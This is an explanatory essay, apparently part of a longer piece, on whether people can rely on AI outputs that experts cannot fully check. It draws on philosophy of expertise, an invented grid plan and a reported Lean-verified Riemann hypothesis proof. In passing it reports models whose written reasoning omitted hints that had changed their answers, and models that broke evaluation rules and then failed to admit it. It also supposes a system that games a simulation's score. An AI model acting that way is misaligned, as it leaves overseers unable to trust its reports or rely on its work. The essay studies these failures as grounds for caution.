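# Acting on AI outputs that human experts cannot fully verify

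## What does it mean to act on an output that no expert can check in full?

An AI output is anything an AI system produces in response to a request, such as a forecast, a computer program or a plan. People who want to act on an output can usually ask an expert to check it first. But as AI systems take on longer and harder tasks, they produce more outputs that no expert can check in full. Experts may understand only some steps of a plan, or understand every step but be unable to predict their combined effect. Someone must still decide whether to carry out the plan, and if they refuse, the problem that prompted the request continues.

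Part of the difficulty is deciding what an incomplete check entitles a person to believe, which is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge. Another part is deciding how much a person must know before doing something that may be hard to undo.

### An invented example

Suppose a company runs the electricity grid in a region with frequent blackouts. It asks an AI system for a remedy, and the system proposes a 40-step plan that requires no new equipment. Each step changes the timing of something the grid already does, such as when a battery store charges or how long a protective relay (a device that disconnects a line carrying too much current) waits before it acts.

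The company's engineers have checked 30 of the steps and found each one sound. The only evidence for another 6 is that a computer simulation of the grid gives good results with those steps in place. Nobody can explain the remaining 4. The company has also tried the plan successfully in one district. It must now decide whether to re-time the whole region, where an error could cut power to homes and hospitals.

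### The chain behind and the chain ahead

A manager who asks why the plan extends a certain relay's delay by two seconds may want to know which computations led the AI system from the company's request to this step. Those computations are the chain behind the output. The manager may instead want to know how the longer delay will affect the flow of current and how that will prevent a blackout. This is the chain ahead of the output, the sequence of causes and effects by which acting on the output produces its results.

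Someone can know how an output was produced without knowing what acting on it will cause. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. One of the methods produced rules that anyone could read, including one that said pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk. Although the rule was fully readable, people could foresee this danger only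 if they also knew how hospitals treated asthmatics.

Reading the rule still helped the researchers, because it showed them where to look. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for a simpler statistical method, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The researchers rejected the networks anyway because, although they could have repaired the asthma error, they could not tell what similar errors the networks contained.

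Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* offers a second illustration from the philosophy of science, Thomas Schelling's model of why neighborhoods segregate. Two types of coin sit on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbors are of the other type, it moves to the nearest empty square, and the moves continue until every coin stays put. The board ends up segregated. The procedure is easy to understand, but understanding it is not enough to explain why any actual city is segregated. That takes evidence that people move for such reasons, and researchers gathered some limited evidence of this only many years later. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits what people can learn about the world from a model more than the model's complexity does. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, notes that other writers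 commonly echo this view. Critics reply that explaining a phenomenon, as opposed to understanding it in some weaker sense, does require insight into the model. Even on their view, a transparent model is not enough. The company could publish every line of its grid simulation and still not know whether the real grid will behave the same way.

An engineer can also see why a longer delay prevents a needless disconnection without needing to know how the AI system arrived at it. Asking the system is an unreliable way to find out. In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked for cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, as the Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).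 Such an explanation may misdescribe how the system reached its output and still correctly describe what the output will do. If the system offers a reason for extending the delay, the engineers can test that reason against what they know of the grid, whether or not it played any part in producing the output.

### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers usually call a process that someone cannot see into "epistemically opaque." *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines the term relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

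What counts as "epistemically relevant" depends on the process and, to some extent, on the person. In Humphreys's example of a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to include. Ordinary opacity can therefore disappear when someone learns more, but Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, stresses that essential opacity cannot. Koskinen considers many widely used AI applications essentially opaque because they are black boxes even to their developers. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) attributes this to the way such systems acquire part of their programming from data, without anyone overseeing the process or knowing exactly what came from where.

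Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which are close to the chain behind an output, but the concept extends naturally to the chain ahead. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, applies it to social and natural processes as well as computational ones, and adds the practical condition that the responsible person must be able to survey the steps *in time*. By that standard, the effects of re-timing a grid may be opaque to the company even though electricity obeys familiar laws.

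Humphreys's definition counts a plan as opaque whether it has one unknown step or 40. Humphreys remarked that readers could define partial opacity for themselves, and San Pedro García (2024), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that opacity in general comes in degrees. A graded definition suits the grid plan better, since the engineers know a good deal about it. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that Humphreys's definition is too narrow because the opacity of simulations involves more than their having too many computations for people to follow. Experts may likewise be unable to check an AI output for reasons other than its size.

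### Why a full check may be out of reach

The most obvious obstacle to checking an output in full is its length. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of roughly 17 million lines of code, more than any human can digest, as Hindustan Times noted in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. An output can be too long to check even if no single line is difficult. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) makes this point about simulations, which have more relevant steps than a human can follow.

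In other cases the output is short enough to read, but checking it takes more time than experts can spare. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in scientific research, where AI systems can generate candidate solutions faster than specialists can review them. The method filters the candidates first, so specialists review only those that remain. The filter rejects as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid ones it wrongly rejects below a set limit.

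*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the shortage will worsen, because more computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making outputs cheaper to produce, while scarce expertise and slow feedback keep verification expensive. On this account, organizations are likely to deploy unverified work instead of waiting, much as some programmers already run AI-written code that they have not read. Money can at least ease a shortage of time. The grid company could hire more engineers or postpone the decision, and it can weigh the expense against the harm of further blackouts.

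More time and money do not help experts check an output that rests on ideas none of them has. The LessWrong forum entry *strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone from the 10th century trying to guess how people in the 20th century might cool a house. That person could suggest building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but could not suggest an air conditioner. Even with the exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the device to cool anything until someone explained how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

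According to the same entry, how often experts should expect to meet a solution like the air conditioner depends on how well people know the domain. Human psychology is complex and poorly understood, so surprising strategies are likely there. Chemistry is understood well enough that no intelligence should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Grids fall somewhere between. Their physics is mostly understood, but their behavior also depends on millions of customers and on many devices reacting to one another. The 4 unexplained steps might therefore exploit something the engineers have never thought of, or they might be merely intricate, useless, or wrong. An engineer who cannot explain a step usually cannot tell which.

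### Forms of partial comprehension

Partial comprehension means understanding some steps of a plan, or each step on its own, but not how the steps together produce the result. It takes several forms, which call for different responses.

The most visible form of incomplete checking is a gap that the experts can identify. The engineers know which 4 steps they cannot explain, so they can study those steps further, ask the AI system for alternatives, or simulate what happens without them.

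A less visible form arises when experts understand every step but not the steps' combined effect. Each of Schelling's coins will stay where up to 70% of its neighbors differ from it, yet the board segregates. Humphreys cites the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a person who knew everything about water molecules, and had a computer that could track every molecule in a glass, would end up with a mountain of computer tape and no obvious way to find turbulence or temperature in it. On the grid, two relays might each have a sensible delay, but after a particular fault both might disconnect their lines at the same moment and push the current onto a third line that cannot carry it. Neither setting contains a mistake, so an engineer who reviewed them one at a time would approve both and mark nothing as doubtful. Explaining the last 4 steps would therefore not complete the engineers' understanding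 of the plan.

Comprehension can also be conditional, when the steps make sense only if the experts accept premises that the AI system supplied. Suppose the system schedules a power station based on its own claim that factories in the region will cut their demand within ten minutes of a price signal. The engineers can follow the reasoning from the claim to the schedule, but they have verified only that the schedule would be right if the claim were true. The 10th-century reader is in the same position after hearing a lecture on pressure and temperature from the person who drew the blueprint. The design now makes sense to the reader, but the reasons for believing in it come from the same source as the design. The engineers can address this by testing the claim separately, for example by sending a price signal to a few factories and measuring what they do.

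Parts of a plan may fit more than one of these descriptions. The engineers know what each of the 6 simulated steps changes, but they rely on the model to predict the steps' combined effect. If the AI system also provided the model's assumptions, the engineers' understanding is also conditional on those assumptions.

### Expecting a result without knowing the route

Even with these gaps, someone could reasonably expect the plan to work, because people often predict the end of a process whose steps they cannot predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the classic example in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, though he doubts that humans could check a vastly more capable system's plans at all. Yudkowsky cannot guess which moves Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, will make against an ordinary grandmaster, since anyone who could guess them all would play as well as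 Kasparov. He can still predict that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. This prediction has content because a draw or a loss would refute it.

Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science fiction author Vernor Vinge, who found he could not convincingly write a character smarter than himself. As the other player gets more capable, an observer becomes less sure of each move and more sure of the outcome.

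Arbital explains the logic with the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. On every turn the observer has the same expectations about both players' next move, but very different expectations about who will win. When Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, the observer should infer that it has found a good move and that the game will go worse for its opponent, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

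The company faces the same problem in interpreting its 4 unexplained steps. A baffling step may be the cleverest part of the plan if the AI system resembles Deep Blue, but it is a warning sign if the system resembles RandomBlue, at least on this task. The company cannot tell which from the step alone, so it needs evidence about the system that produced it.

Yudkowsky spells out what that evidence must cover in a second example, in which a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he confidently expects to arrive. His expectation depends on his friend wanting him to catch the flight, being able to plan a route, and knowing the city well enough to follow it. These facts about the driver and the driver's knowledge of the city support a conclusion about the destination, even though Yudkowsky doesn't know the route. In the terms used above,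 a few general facts about the chain behind can justify an expectation about where the chain ahead will end, even when the details of both are unknown.

In chess, the aim is the easiest of these facts to establish, because the rules define winning and a serious player wants to win. With an AI system, the aim has to be established separately. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five sometimes broke a task's rules to complete it, as Help Net Security reported in *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The grid company asked for fewer blackouts, but a system might have searched for whatever timing scores best in the simulation, or for one that shortens outages in the districts that report them and lengthens them elsewhere. Greater skill would not correct such a mismatch between the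 system's aim and the company's.

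## Is this different from relying on a human expert?

The grid company's directors probably could not check even the 30 steps that their engineers approved. They rely on the engineers, who rely on relay manufacturers, textbooks and the programmers who wrote the simulation. If it is reasonable to act on the word of a person whose reasoning one cannot follow, it may seem just as reasonable to act on an AI system's output. Whether the two cases are alike depends on what makes it reasonable to rely on people.

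### Believing what one cannot check

Hardwig (1985) started the modern discussion in *Epistemic Dependence* by asking how a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it. He argued that a layperson is rational in believing a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. For example, the layperson may know that the expert has studied the matter long and systematically. This holds even if the layperson could never learn to do the research and would not understand the expert's evidence.

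Hardwig defends this conclusion by pointing out what follows from denying it. A complex society knows far more than any one member could check, so if people could rationally believe only what they had checked, their beliefs would become less rational as the society learned more. A person who tried to think everything through alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than one who deferred to experts. B can ask other experts whether A is any good, but then B depends on those experts too.

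Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then divided up the analysis, measuring 300,000 events to find the 47 they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained, and no single person could have done the experiment. If most modern science counts as knowledge, then either a person can know something "vicariously," without having the evidence for it, or a group can know something that none of its members knows.

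Hardwig also holds that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim, because B's learning that A has evidence does not strengthen the case for it. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) questions this part of the argument but argues that we can accept dependence on experts without it. The dispute makes little difference to someone deciding whether to act, because on either view B's reasons are worth little if A's are bad.

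For the grid plan, a more important condition is Hardwig's requirement that a chain of appeals to authority end with someone who has the evidence. The 30 approved steps meet this condition because the directors rely on engineers who checked them. For the 4 unexplained steps, the directors rely on the engineers, who rely on the AI system, where the chain ends. Hardwig's argument covers those steps only if an AI system can take the expert's place.

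### Who answers for the output

Koskinen argues that an opaque AI system cannot take the place of a human colleague. Most philosophers who followed Hardwig hold that scientists who work together must trust one another, not just rely on one another. Unlike reliance, which can only be disappointed, trust can be betrayed, so it makes sense only toward those who can take responsibility for what they do. A scientist trusts that colleagues followed accepted procedures, reported honestly and made acceptable trade-offs between risks.

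Ordinary instruments fit this picture. People who cross a bridge trust the engineers who designed it, and a scientist can use a device without understanding it because someone else understands it and can answer for it. Koskinen objects that many AI systems are opaque even to their developers, so nobody understands them well enough to answer for them. There may also be nobody who made the value judgments built into their results. One of the 4 steps might prevent many brief outages but cause a rare long one, even though nobody at the company or the developer decided that this was a fair trade-off.

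Several philosophers have pointed out that human minds are opaque too. Koskinen answers that scientists accept a claim because of its public justification, not because of the mental process that led to it. Researchers must give a justification that others can examine, but it need not resemble how they first arrived at the idea. For the same reason, she sees no difficulty in using opaque AI to suggest hypotheses that people then justify separately. By this standard, the 30 approved steps would be acceptable wherever they came from, because the engineers' own checks support them, but the 4 unexplained steps have no such support.

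Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen sets too high a standard for taking responsibility. Parents are commonly liable for the damage a three-year-old causes, although they do not fully understand why the child acts as it does. Researchers do not fully understand their own thinking, so by Koskinen's standard not even they could take responsibility for their work. Peters proposes a weaker standard, under which people can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He thinks external checks such as replication, reporting rules and validation make science trustworthy, and that developers can apply similar checks to AI. He allows that the existing checks on AI may be less thorough than those on scientists. He also warns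 that Koskinen's standard could excuse AI companies from responsibility for their products.

Peters is right that people can be responsible for things they do not understand. But a parent's liability for a child does not help anyone predict what the child will do. If the AI developer promised to pay for any blackout, the company could hold the developer to account and might take the promise as a sign of confidence, but it would still not know whether the 4 steps were safe. By Peters's standard, that depends on whether the system is reliable, and therefore on what counts as evidence of reliability.

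### Reliability in place of understanding

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer a detailed answer that they call computational reliabilism. They wrote it for computer simulations, and Durán later extended it to machine learning. On their account, a person who believes a computer's result is justified if the process behind it is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs and not false ones. Nobody has to inspect each step of the computation. People do, however, need reasons for thinking the process reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reasons:

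- verification and validation, which test whether a program computes what its designers intended and whether its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives changes in the assumptions
- the history of the method's successes and failures
- expert knowledge

None of these requires an explanation of any particular result, so the account could in principle justify accepting the 4 steps. The company would need records of the system's earlier grid plans, including the failures. It would also need a simulation that had predicted the behavior of real grids, and runs showing that the plan still works when demand or weather changes. The company has only one success in one district. The 30 sound steps are also part of the record, but they may be a poor guide to the other 4, because engineers could understand those 30 and the system may be less dependable where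 its proposals depart from what engineers know.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the original account leaves out the user. If a robot's screen reads "door, 100%," a novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the robot's limits will be more careful. The same output can lead one person to reliable beliefs and another to unreliable ones, so reliability is a property of the person and the machine together. Their main example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, and an officer who does not know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory. They also argue that the more harm errors would do, the more often a process must be right to count as reliable.

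Critics object that knowing a process is reliable on average does not help people recognize when it fails. In *Inscrutable processes* (forthcoming in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*), Ferreira makes this point about a bank manager who follows a lending algorithm. Even if the manager's beliefs meet the reliabilist standard, the manager cannot tell when the algorithm will go wrong, how to repair it or whom to hold accountable. Koskinen cites an experiment in which researchers printed a small colorful patch that made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. A scientist would notice a seagull labeled as a toaster but might well miss a subtler error.

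Schmidt and Blatt's proposed additions partly meet this objection. Independent certifiers would examine a system using a "construction model" that lists its main parts and design choices, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. This gives certifiers some idea of the errors to expect, and trained users can then watch for the conditions that cause them. Relying on such a model also means that reliabilists cannot do without transparency altogether. In the grid case, a certifier might find that the system had never planned for a network with so much wind power, which would be useful but would not reveal what a particular unexplained delay does.

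### Credentials and second opinions

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, starts from why people defer to professionals. Patients seldom understand a doctor's reasoning, but they trust doctors because institutions test and license them and can take the license away. Agreement among the many independent experts in a field is also an imperfect but useful sign that they are right. Ross argues that people want transparency in AI mainly to know whether a system is trustworthy, and that they could find this out in other ways. They could rely on certification, or give the same problem to several models with different designs and training data and see whether they reach the same decision.

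In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) defends this way of reasoning. According to Bell, comparing an AI system with human experts is sound if the features that make an expert worth relying on have counterparts in the system, and no known difference between the two prevents those counterparts from doing the same for the system. Past accuracy and bias have counterparts. Although beliefs and sincerity do not, Bell thinks they hardly affect which of two sources is better to rely on.

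A seemingly more important difference on Bell's list is that human experts can suffer for their mistakes. The threat of losing a license gives an engineer a reason to be careful. Withdrawing an AI system's certificate takes the system out of use, but any pressure to be careful falls on its developer.

The comparison with human experts also gives the company grounds for refusing to defer to an AI system. Hardwig allows laypeople to reject an expert who is biased or acting in bad faith. He notes that these charges matter more coming from a layperson than from a colleague, because a colleague can test the expert's arguments directly. The AI Security Institute found evidence that five leading models break rules to complete their tasks, and such evidence should count against an AI system in the same way.

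Ross herself raises the most serious difficulty, which is that society trusts its licensing bodies because it has seen them succeed over a long time, and nothing comparable exists for AI. She tentatively suggests measuring an AI system's experience in training epochs (complete passes through its training data) instead of years. This reply is weak, because further passes through the same data cannot show that certifiers are good at picking out sound systems. Agreement between models is more promising, and Ross says there may be no better way to establish that an opaque model is trustworthy. However, models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and she is unsure whether there are enough models that differ sufficiently from each other.

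Where the stakes are high, Ross would consider even a well-certified opaque system only if no person or transparent model has done the task on the same scale, no transparent model could practically do it as well, and nobody can explain the system in the time available. An organization that prefers not to pay for an explanation does not meet the last condition. The benefits must also outweigh the harm from failure.

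Before the company asks how reliable the system is, it should find out whether steps that its engineers understand would prevent as many blackouts, and give the engineers a reasonable time to explain the four steps. If neither effort succeeds, it can put the problem to other AI systems. If they independently propose the same four settings, the company would have some evidence for them. Different proposals would be harder to interpret, because a grid may have several good timings.

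### How much weight the output should carry

Even if the system earns the standing of an expert, the company must still decide what to do with its engineers' opinions. Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, hold that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons altogether, a view known as preemptionism. They argue from the authority's track record. Imagine that the system is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions on relay settings, that an engineer is right about 80%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 23% of questions, and the system will be right in about 83% of those disagreements. An engineer who overruled the system whenever they disagreed would lower the accuracy of the final decisions from 95% to 80%.

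Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks preemptionism is a bad policy for AI. Users may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know, and a system that never hesitates gives them little warning when it is wrong. A doctor who drops their own reasoning in favor of an unexplained diagnosis is left with no medical reasons for it at all. Lange would have people treat the output of an AI authority as one reason among others. They should normally defer to it, but should hold back in any of these cases:

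- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself
- there are signs of bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user knows something that the system probably did not take into account

The track-record argument is also the strongest objection to Lange's view, since giving weight to a less accurate judge seems bound to reduce accuracy. The exceptions provide a reply, because the 95% figure is an average and may not hold if an engineer knows that a crew rewired a substation last week and that the system's data predate the work. A vague feeling that the system is wrong is not an exception, and when no exception applies, Lange's user defers just as a preemptionist would. The main practical difference is that Lange's user keeps looking for exceptions, which Lange expects will also help people keep their skills.

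On this account, a specific worry, such as the possibility that two relays will disconnect their lines at the same moment, would be a reason to hold back, but the engineers' failure to explain the 4 steps is not one by itself. The company would owe the system this kind of deference only if the system had shown sustained accuracy in planning grids and the company could keep checking its reliability and notice signs of trouble. Lange thinks few current AI systems meet such requirements. Some medical imaging tools come close, after rigorous clinical validation on a narrow task, but a system with only one district trial does not.

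### Acting without knowing why

The company can carry out the plan without knowing why it works. Ferreira argues that guidance from an inscrutable source is not automatically inappropriate, and gives the example of two children who stay away from a hot stove. One understands burns, while the other knows only that their parents said not to touch it. Both avoid getting hurt, but the second shows what Ferreira calls "mere conformity," doing the right thing without knowing what makes it right. People conform in this way whenever they follow medical advice they could not have worked out themselves. If they refused to, they could achieve only what each could reason out alone.

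This argument requires evidence that following the guidance leads to the intended end systematically rather than by luck. Ferreira assumes that the process works and asks only whether its inscrutability is itself an objection. If the argument is sound, the company should not reject the 4 steps merely because nobody can explain them, but it still needs evidence that they work.

Ferreira acknowledges that mere conformity has a serious weakness, because people who do not know why guidance works cannot safely extend it to new situations. A bank manager may notice that the lending algorithm considers customer reviews, but will not know how much weight to give them in a case the algorithm has not judged. The grid's operators would face the same problem if a major line were down for repairs and they had to decide whether an unexplained delay was still safe. If the plan did not cover that case, they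 could not work out the answer without knowing the purpose of the delay.

People might follow a faulty process into something worse than doing nothing. Ferreira replies to this worry that doing nothing also has consequences, and that there is no general way to tell which failure would be worse. This reply is persuasive when people have little idea what will happen if they do not act. The grid company has a fairly good idea, because it has used its present settings for years and seen the blackouts that occur under them. It may also be able to leave out the 4 steps and test the rest of the plan.

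### Where the accounts disagree

None of these accounts would support using the 4 steps across the whole region on the evidence of one district trial. They would disagree if the system had planned 200 similar grids and careful records showed very few failures. Durán and Formanek could then accept the steps without an explanation, and Ferreira would have no objection. Schmidt and Blatt would also want to know that the failure rate was low enough for a network that supplies hospitals, and that the operators understood the system's limits. Ross would still ask whether steps that people understand could work as well. Koskinen would still object that nobody could answer for the choices inside the system, even if its record were perfect. But her argument is about how science produces knowledge, and does not imply that a company may never rely on a machine it cannot explain.

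Suppose that, despite this record, an engineer objects to one of the 4 steps because of a recent change to the local network. A preemptionist would go ahead because the system is right more often than the engineer. Lange would have the company wait until it had given the system the new information or tested the step under the new conditions.

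## Why do mathematicians accept a proof that nobody has read?

In November 2026, mathematicians accepted an AI-assisted proof of the most famous open problem in their field. Nobody had read the proof, and the mathematician who released it admitted that he did not yet understand all of it. Mathematicians accepted it because computer programs had checked every step and people had checked that the final statement was the one they cared about. These checks let them accept the proof without first settling whether the AI system was reliable, whereas a company that relies on an expert it cannot follow, whether a person or an AI system, needs some reason to think the expert reliable.

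### The proof and its certification

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number (a number with a real part and an imaginary part) into another. The function equals zero at every negative even integer. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given number can differ from mathematicians' estimates. Hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if Riemann was right, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

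Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on November 20, 2026, in a four-page note on his website. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI model. He wrote that he had steered the work toward a promising approach, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He released code instead of a paper, with 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files by the count in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

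The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. It builds on Mathlib, a shared Lean library of definitions and theorems. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026): "We have full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct." The Mathlib Initiative and the nonprofit that develops Lean endorsed the statement.

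### How a computer checks a proof

In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" works like a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. To conclude B from it, one must supply a proof of A. A small program called the kernel checks that what was supplied proves exactly A, and it does this for every inference, back to the axioms. Unlike many plans, a proof can be verified by checking each step separately, because a valid inference stays valid whatever the other steps are.

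The kernel applies the same rules whether a person, an AI system or a random process wrote the code, so mathematicians did not need to judge Claude's honesty or record. The kernel rejects any step that breaks the rules, so even a baffling step is as sound as an obvious one if it passes.

A proof can still assume what it ought to prove. Lean lets authors declare new axioms or leave a placeholder where a proof should go, so checkers list everything a theorem depends on. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that Alpöge's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

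A later result shows why the list matters. On November 29, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to a wider family of functions. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the company's code passes the checks but takes three outside theorems as axioms, and someone still has to confirm that these axioms match the theorems Axiom Math cites. Until then, the checks establish only that the extension holds if the three axioms are true.

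### Who checks the checker?

The kernel is software, and Lean has had bugs. The main safeguard, according to Hindustan Times, is that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Sutherland ran the proof through nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, which accepted it in about 28 minutes. Another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, at first reached its limit on computing steps in five of the files, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

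Independent kernels offer less protection against a flaw in the logic they all implement, because they could all make the same error. To address this, the joint statement cited formal proofs that con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, cannot accept an incorrect proof. The communities also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

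These precautions address weaknesses in Lean. It has a command that speeds up large calculations by accepting the result of a compiled program without a kernel check. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) describes a test in which Lean accepted a proof of a contradiction because a small checker had been compiled from an outdated definition. A proof that uses this command depends on an extra axiom. Sutherland found that the Riemann proof depends only on the three standard axioms, so it does not use the command.

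*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that a few checks in Sutherland's log were still running on November 22, including another pass of the complete export through Lean's own kernel. By then dozens of people had recompiled the code without finding an error. A mistake in the reasoning would now go undetected only if several different programs all missed it.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

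No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what people intend. Suppose someone writing the Riemann hypothesis in Lean accidentally restricted it to zeros whose real part is greater than 1. The zeta function has no zeros there, so the statement "every such zero has real part 1/2" would be true because there are none to consider. The proof would be short and every kernel would correctly accept it, but the Riemann hypothesis would still be open.

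A mistake in a definition has the same effect. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a Lean proof that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Another member of the forum pointed to a line of the code marked in a comment as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function. A theorem about a placeholder can pass every check without establishing anything about the zeta function.

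On the day of the announcement, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his certainty at "98 or 99 percent," according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* He said that Lean is a robust checker, but that people have to make sure it is checking the claim they want.

For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could check the formal statement by reading very little. Mathlib's version says that if the zeta function is zero at a number, and the number is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then its real part is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added this statement to Mathlib. That was more than a year before there was a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the statement to make it easier to prove. The project also used its definitions to prove well-known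 results, including Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and those proofs would probably have failed if the definitions were badly wrong.

Two comparison tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Such tools are strict. In a different project, *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) reports that changing a constant in the target statement from 0.0005811 to 0.0005812 made one of them, Comparator, reject the proof. But these tools can only compare one formal statement with another. When a team used AI agents to formalize a theorem from quantum computing in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), an author of the original paper helped audit the main statement, tracing each definition down to Lean's basic terms.

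### The four-color theorem and the demand for surveyability

Mathematicians had argued about computer proofs long before Lean existed. The four-color theorem says that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions have the same color. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by breaking the problem into cases and writing programs to check them, since there were too many to check by hand.

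The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can follow it from beginning to end. Nobody could do this with the computer's part of the four-color proof, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on an experiment in which a computer ran a program and produced a result. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians could call the four-color result a theorem only if they changed what they meant by "proof."

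Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius named Simon. Simon begins by giving ordinary proofs, but later he announces results and says he has verified them himself. The Martians accept these too, and "Simon says" becomes a form of proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

Two replies appeared in 1980. In *Computer Proof*, Paul Teller argued that surveyability is not part of what makes something a proof. People need it only because they usually cannot check a proof without surveying it, and a computer gives them another way to check. In *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof*, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that experiment was not new to mathematics, because a mathematician who relies on a long calculation already assumes that whoever did it was competent and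 wrote down the result correctly.

Later events favored the replies. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* reports that confidence in the four-color theorem grew over the years, especially after a simpler proof appeared that still used a computer. By 2005 there was also a formal proof. Meanwhile, human checking reached its limits. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive calculations. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that referees at a leading journal worked on the proof for years and could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

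Proof assistants such as Lean also weaken Tymoczko's objection. In 1976, Appel and Haken's readers had to trust code written for that one proof, whereas a Lean kernel checks every Lean proof, so years of other work have tested it. People now have to survey only the kernel and the statement, which are small enough to read. Tymoczko was right that an empirical element remains, because the machines have to work properly. A person who believed the Riemann hypothesis only because Claude said so would be in the Martians' position, but people who rely on a kernel know the rules it applies and can repeat its checks.

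### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

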